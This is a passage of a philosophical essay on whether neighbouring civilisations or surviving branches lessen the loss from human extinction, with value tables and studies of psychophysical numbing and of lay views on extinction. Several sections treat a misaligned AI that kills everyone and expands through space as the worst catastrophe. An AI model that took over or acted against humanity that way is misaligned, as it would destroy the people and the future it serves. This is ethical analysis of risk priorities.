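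I therefore think the 84% figure shows which universes should dominate our decisions only if we already accept evidential decision theory and the additive view. It isn't the probability that somebody will use our galaxies if we die out.

### What the loss shrinks to

Suppose r is 0.84 anyway. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% was worth 0.01V, and the alternative, making every surviving future 1% better, was worth 0.008V. If the catastrophe is extinction that leaves space empty, the comparison depends on u.

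| Value of others' use compared with ours (u) | Loss from extinction | Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% | Making surviving futures 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16V | 0.0016V | 0.008V |
| 0.5 | 0.58V | 0.0058V | 0.008V |
| −0.5 | 1.42V | 0.0142V | 0.008V |

If neighbours would make equally good use of the space, the rival project is five times as good as the first, and it is better whenever u is above about 0.24. If they would fill space with suffering, u is negative, and preventing extinction is worth more than if we were alone, because our survival also stops them from using the space. Someone who follows causal decision theory and uses the cautious model can ignore most of this, because with r at 0.01 and u at 1, the first project is still worth 0.0099V.

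Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues for giving more attention to improving the future. It claims that we should focus exclusively on existential risk only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and it finds inadequate reason to believe that they are. Neighbouring civilisations that would use our region well would be another reason to doubt this, because if u is 1, a future without us still keeps 84% of the value our descendants would have produced.

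### Empty space and occupied space

Neighbours can make up for a catastrophe only if it leaves our region of space free. A pathogen that kills everyone would leave it free, but an AI that kills everyone and then spreads from galaxy to galaxy would occupy it. If nothing that AI builds has any value, all of V is lost. The table compares several catastrophes on the assumption that neighbours would use the space as well as we would, and it leaves out the harm to people alive at the time.

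| Catastrophe | What happens to our space | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Empty until neighbours arrive | 0.16V |
| A permanent tyranny never leaves the solar system | Nearly all empty until neighbours arrive | About 0.16V |
| An AI takes over, expands and creates nothing of value | Occupied | V |
| Vacuum decay spreads at the speed of light | Destroyed, along with space that neighbours held | More than V |

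Taking one percentage point off the risk of an expanding AI takeover is then worth 0.01V, about six times as much as taking a point off the risk of extinction by pandemic. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* also concludes that work against nuclear war and biological weapons becomes less important for the long term, while keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space becomes more important. By the same reasoning, an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would do much less lasting damage than one that settled the galaxy.

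This counts directly against the pandemic researcher's choice of field. If a pandemic killed all humans, another civilisation might arise on Earth, since a human pathogen would spare most other animals and the planet has about a billion habitable years left. This would raise r even with no aliens within reach. But if the evolution of our kind of intelligence was a hard step, meaning one that usually takes longer than a planet's habitable lifetime, it probably wouldn't happen again in time.

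### How well others would use it

The case for a high u rests on the idea that humanity is probably typical of civilisations that reach space. Riché argued that value would be similar across civilisations in a post for *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an online event in March 2025. A note in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* adds that if you value something only because humans value it, then to be impartial you should also value what aliens value only because their species does.

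That argument proves too much, because it also applies to an AI that values paperclips. If we have to count whatever anybody wants, an AI takeover stops looking like a loss. One reader made nearly the same point to Riché, saying that releasing a misaligned AI seemed fairly similar to letting other civilisations take over. To rank the AI takeover as worse, Riché needs a reason to think aliens would do more good with the space than the AI would. One possible reason is that aliens who evolved in groups could have learned to cooperate and to care for their young, while an AI need not have done either. But this is a guess, since nobody has encountered such minds.

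Soares's doubts about rescue by aliens suggest much less overlap. If aliens' preferences have almost nothing in common with ours, u is close to zero, and extinction loses nearly all of V however much space they take. The average could also be near zero because the neighbours vary greatly. For example, u would be zero if half of them would do as much good as we would and the other half would do an equal amount of harm.

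The same reader gave another reason to prefer a human future, which is that we can influence what our descendants do but not what aliens do. Suppose that an excellent future is worth 100 and a middling one 1, and that we and our neighbours each have a 10% chance of an excellent one. Both futures are then worth 10.9 on average, and u is 1. If we could raise our own chance to 20%, our future would be worth 20.8 and u would fall to 0.52. Extinction would then lose 56% of the value of our future instead of 16%. So being able to steer our future makes survival more important, but only to the extent that somebody does steer it, and the high value of r already favoured that kind of work.

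### The people already here

Neighbouring civilisations that arrive in a billion years would not replace any of the eight billion people alive today. The pandemic researcher's programme saves an expected 8 million of these people, whatever the values of r and u.

The neighbours also can't make the famine programme the better choice for someone who adds up all future lives. If our future would contain 10¹⁷ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 100 trillion of them in expectation. With r at 0.84 and u at 1, the gain shrinks to the equivalent of 16 trillion, still far more than the 20 million people the famine programme would save. She might reasonably move from preventing pandemics to preventing an AI takeover or improving what our descendants do with the space they get.

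## What the knowledge does to motivation

Someone can accept that survivors elsewhere don't change her reasons to reduce existential risk and still find it harder to motivate herself to work. How the thought of those survivors affects people is a psychological question, separate from the ethical question of how it should affect them.

The direct evidence is a handful of online remarks. Scott Alexander accepted that a big world doesn't change ordinary expectations, but said that it "takes a lot of the oomph out of" reducing existential risk. Saving all of humanity motivated him far more than slightly lowering the percentage of branches that end in destruction. Another reader agreed that lowering the percentage sounded worse, but pointed out that the expected number of lives saved is the same. Alexander replied with his comparison with pandas, and added that giving more weight to lives that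 exist anyway is hard to get excited about.

They were discussing an essay by a writer known as Roko, who warned that the idea could be emotionally dangerous. He compared it to an acid that might dissolve everything we care about. His reason was that near-copies of us make every decision we reject, and every victory and defeat happens somewhere. Even so, he thought there might be strong practical reasons to take the idea seriously if it is true.

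In late 2025, a researcher said online that he was anxious about everyone dying. To ease the anxiety, Wei Dai suggested remembering that we live in a tiny corner of reality, and that it is unclear what human history implies about how well the whole of reality is going. The researcher did not believe in a multiverse of mathematical structures, but he found quantum branches and infinite space more plausible and took some comfort from the idea that some branches could survive. He said this would not make him worry less about suffering on a huge scale, or about his friends and family dying, because he cares about what he can affect and observe.

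So the thought weakened one person's motivation and slightly eased another's fear. Neither of them said that he had actually worked less.

### A life among many

Alexander's reaction resembles what Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) call psychophysical numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, they found that saving a fixed number of lives seems less worthwhile to people when more lives are at risk, much as a candle makes less visible difference in a bright room than in a dark one.

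In one of their studies, 54 students imagined they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a transport programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp's programme and −0.20 for the large camp's. Nearly all the students recognised that both programmes would save the same number of people, but 44% still said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp.

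Another 162 students judged whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they chose to send the plane 93% of the time to small camps and 59% of the time to large ones. (These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

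In the last study, 165 students decided how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same minimum for every disease, with a median of 100 lives.

None of these studies mentioned other worlds. But in a big world, besides the people the pandemic researcher might save, there are an unlimited number she can't, including people about to die in distant regions. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* notes that people become less willing to help as the total number in need grows, even when the total includes victims nobody can help.

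Alexander, however, was thinking of people who would be safe whatever he did. The closest match is a large refugee camp where the plane would raise the water supply from 93% to 95% of what the camp needed. The researcher's programme similarly raises the weight of the surviving branches from 98.0% to 98.1%. Students rated the plane higher in camps that were already better supplied (5.73 compared with 5.27), but the size of the camp made about four times as much difference to their ratings. If this carries over to branches, knowing that most of them are safe would do little to offset the numbing effect of a vast total.

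Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues regard numbing as a mistake because they think that, in most circumstances, the value of saving a given number of people should not depend on how many others remain in danger. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls the pattern incoherent, since people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk but value it less when it is one of many. On an additive view, these criticisms are clearly right. Alexander's reaction need not be the same mistake, because he gave a reason for it, namely that humanity would exist anyway.

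To tell the two apart, the researcher could imagine hearing that another trillion people are in danger in some distant region. That news would not make anything she values safer. If it weakens her motivation, numbing is the cause, and she should try to resist it.

The way she describes her work may help. When the students compared treatments that would save 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000 people, 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved and only 16% by the percentage of those at risk who were saved. The treatment that saved the most people saved the smallest percentage. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite research on how people perceive wars. According to a formula fitted to people's answers, a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large, but nearly ten times as large when people saw the deaths as a daily figure. So the researcher might do better to think of her programme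 as saving an expected 8 million people than as moving a thousandth of the coming branches. Both descriptions are accurate if the 2% risk is a fact about branches.

### Who thinks extinction is special

Survivors elsewhere can make extinction seem less bad only to someone who thinks it is bad for reasons beyond the deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how common that belief is, using a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

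Different groups read different versions, and the table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad. The British study had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
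| Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The difference between zebras and people fits Alexander's remark that he cares about pandas more as a species and people more as individuals. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences unless something reminds them.

They also questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Only 28 of them read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, and 24 of those (86%) found extinction uniquely bad.

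This study did not mention other worlds either. Its results suggest that news of survivors elsewhere should matter least to the general public, who mostly object to the deaths, and most to people who work on existential risk. But some of those people may be trying to save something irreplaceable, while others are counting future lives, and the news should matter only to the first group. A version of the experiment in which a similar humanity flourishes somewhere we can never reach could separate the two groups.

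Even if learning about survival elsewhere changed people's beliefs, it might not change their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people, which lowered the median answer about extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when asked to weigh extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, this half gave it almost the same priority as the other half did (0.64 compared with 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). In a separate study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value made no difference to priorities.

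The survey respondents may rarely think about this subject. Someone who has chosen a career because of an argument is probably more sensitive to changes in that argument.

### Strangers who inherit nothing

A big world might also affect motivation through our need for successors. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to suppose that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Most of us would care, even though we would already be dead, and many projects would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for example, may not expect a cure in her lifetime, and a cure would matter mostly for the people it helped over many years.

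The asteroid is horrifying partly because it would kill people we love. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but most people become apathetic, even about sex. Scheffler finds it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, though not in friendship or relief from pain. If so, the birth of strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival.

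He offers this as a conjecture. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that so many activities would lose their appeal. Frankfurt thought that whatever we value for its own sake might still appeal to us.

If Scheffler is right, duplicates in distant regions might seem to provide the successors we need. In a footnote, he discusses a similar case in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears on Earth just as humans die out. He thinks they might console us somewhat, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts they would seem as good to us as human survivors. Duplicates are as much like us as anyone could be, but their history runs alongside ours rather than continuing it.

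Suppose that humanity here is about to end, and that the cancer researcher learns that laboratories in distant regions will find a cure. If she wanted patients somewhere to have one, they will, but they would have had it without her, so the news gives her no reason to go back to the laboratory. Scheffler also thinks of people as custodians who pass on what they value. A woman who teaches old songs may be glad that duplicates of her pupils will go on singing them, but the duplicates learned the songs from her duplicate, not from her. And if part of what we want is to be missed, so that the future is like "a party one had to leave early", the survivors in distant regions can't miss her, because she was never among them.

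People in branches that divide from ours in the future can inherit the work we do before the division. Suppose a scholar plans to spend thirty years on a dictionary, and history divides after twenty. In one branch humanity becomes infertile, and in the other it continues. People in the second branch inherit her first twenty years of work, but nobody born after the division will use the ten years of work she does in the infertile branch. Before the division, she has as much reason to continue as she would in a single world with some chance of survival. Afterwards, the scholar in the infertile branch can take comfort in knowing that people in the other branch have her earlier work, but their survival gives her no reason to finish the dictionary.

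Scheffler adds that we would not be satisfied with a drug that made us falsely believe in a human future, because we think the value of our projects depends on humanity actually having a future. By that standard, the scholar's consolation is justified only to the extent that the case for many worlds is strong.

Preventing extinction is less likely to lose its meaning in this way than compiling dictionaries or researching cancer. Scheffler points out that people in an infertile world would still care whether anyone came after them, so humanity's survival matters to us whether or not we expect it.

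### Whether comfort must weaken effort

In Scheffler's account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being open to certain emotions about it, and seeing it as a source of reasons to act. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to take comfort in survival elsewhere and still work just as hard to prevent extinction here. If that comfort made her completely calm about extinction here, it would be doubtful that she still valued what it would destroy.

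But extinction threatens several things, and she can be calmer about one than about the others. Suppose a ferry sinks with a man's two daughters on board, and he hears that one has reached the shore. He no longer fears losing both, but he has just as much reason to search for the other. Similarly, the pandemic researcher can grieve less for humanity as a kind, but the eight billion people here are in as much danger as before. Her obligations to them never depended on their being the only humans, and Knutzen and Lewis both relied on such local reasons.

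People whose reasons are local, or who simply add up lives, can therefore accept the consolation and work as hard as ever. Alexander can't do so quite as consistently, because he also values the existence of humanity. The work is worth less to him in a big world, and it would be reasonable for him to feel less driven.

How much comfort a big world offers also depends on what a person was hoping for. A large enough world practically guarantees that humanity will flourish somewhere, which comforts someone who hoped for that, but it also practically guarantees horrible suffering somewhere, which is no comfort to someone who hoped there would be none. In the anxious researcher's reply to Dai, the survival of some branches comforted him about extinction but not about extreme suffering. A researcher who takes comfort from distant survivors should also admit that many civilisations like ours are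 dying out and that she can do nothing for them.

Comfort might help some people work better. Suppose fear keeps the pandemic researcher awake, and she would get 10% more done if she worried less. If the reduction in risk is proportional to the work she does, her programme would lower the risk by 0.11 percentage points instead of 0.10 and save another 800,000 people in expectation. But if the same comfort led her to work a quarter less, the programme would save 2 million fewer. She can't tell which is more likely from the remarks of a few people online or from the experiments on refugees and extinction. If she does relax because 98.1% of the coming branches will survive, she should remember that the figure would be 98.0% without her programme.
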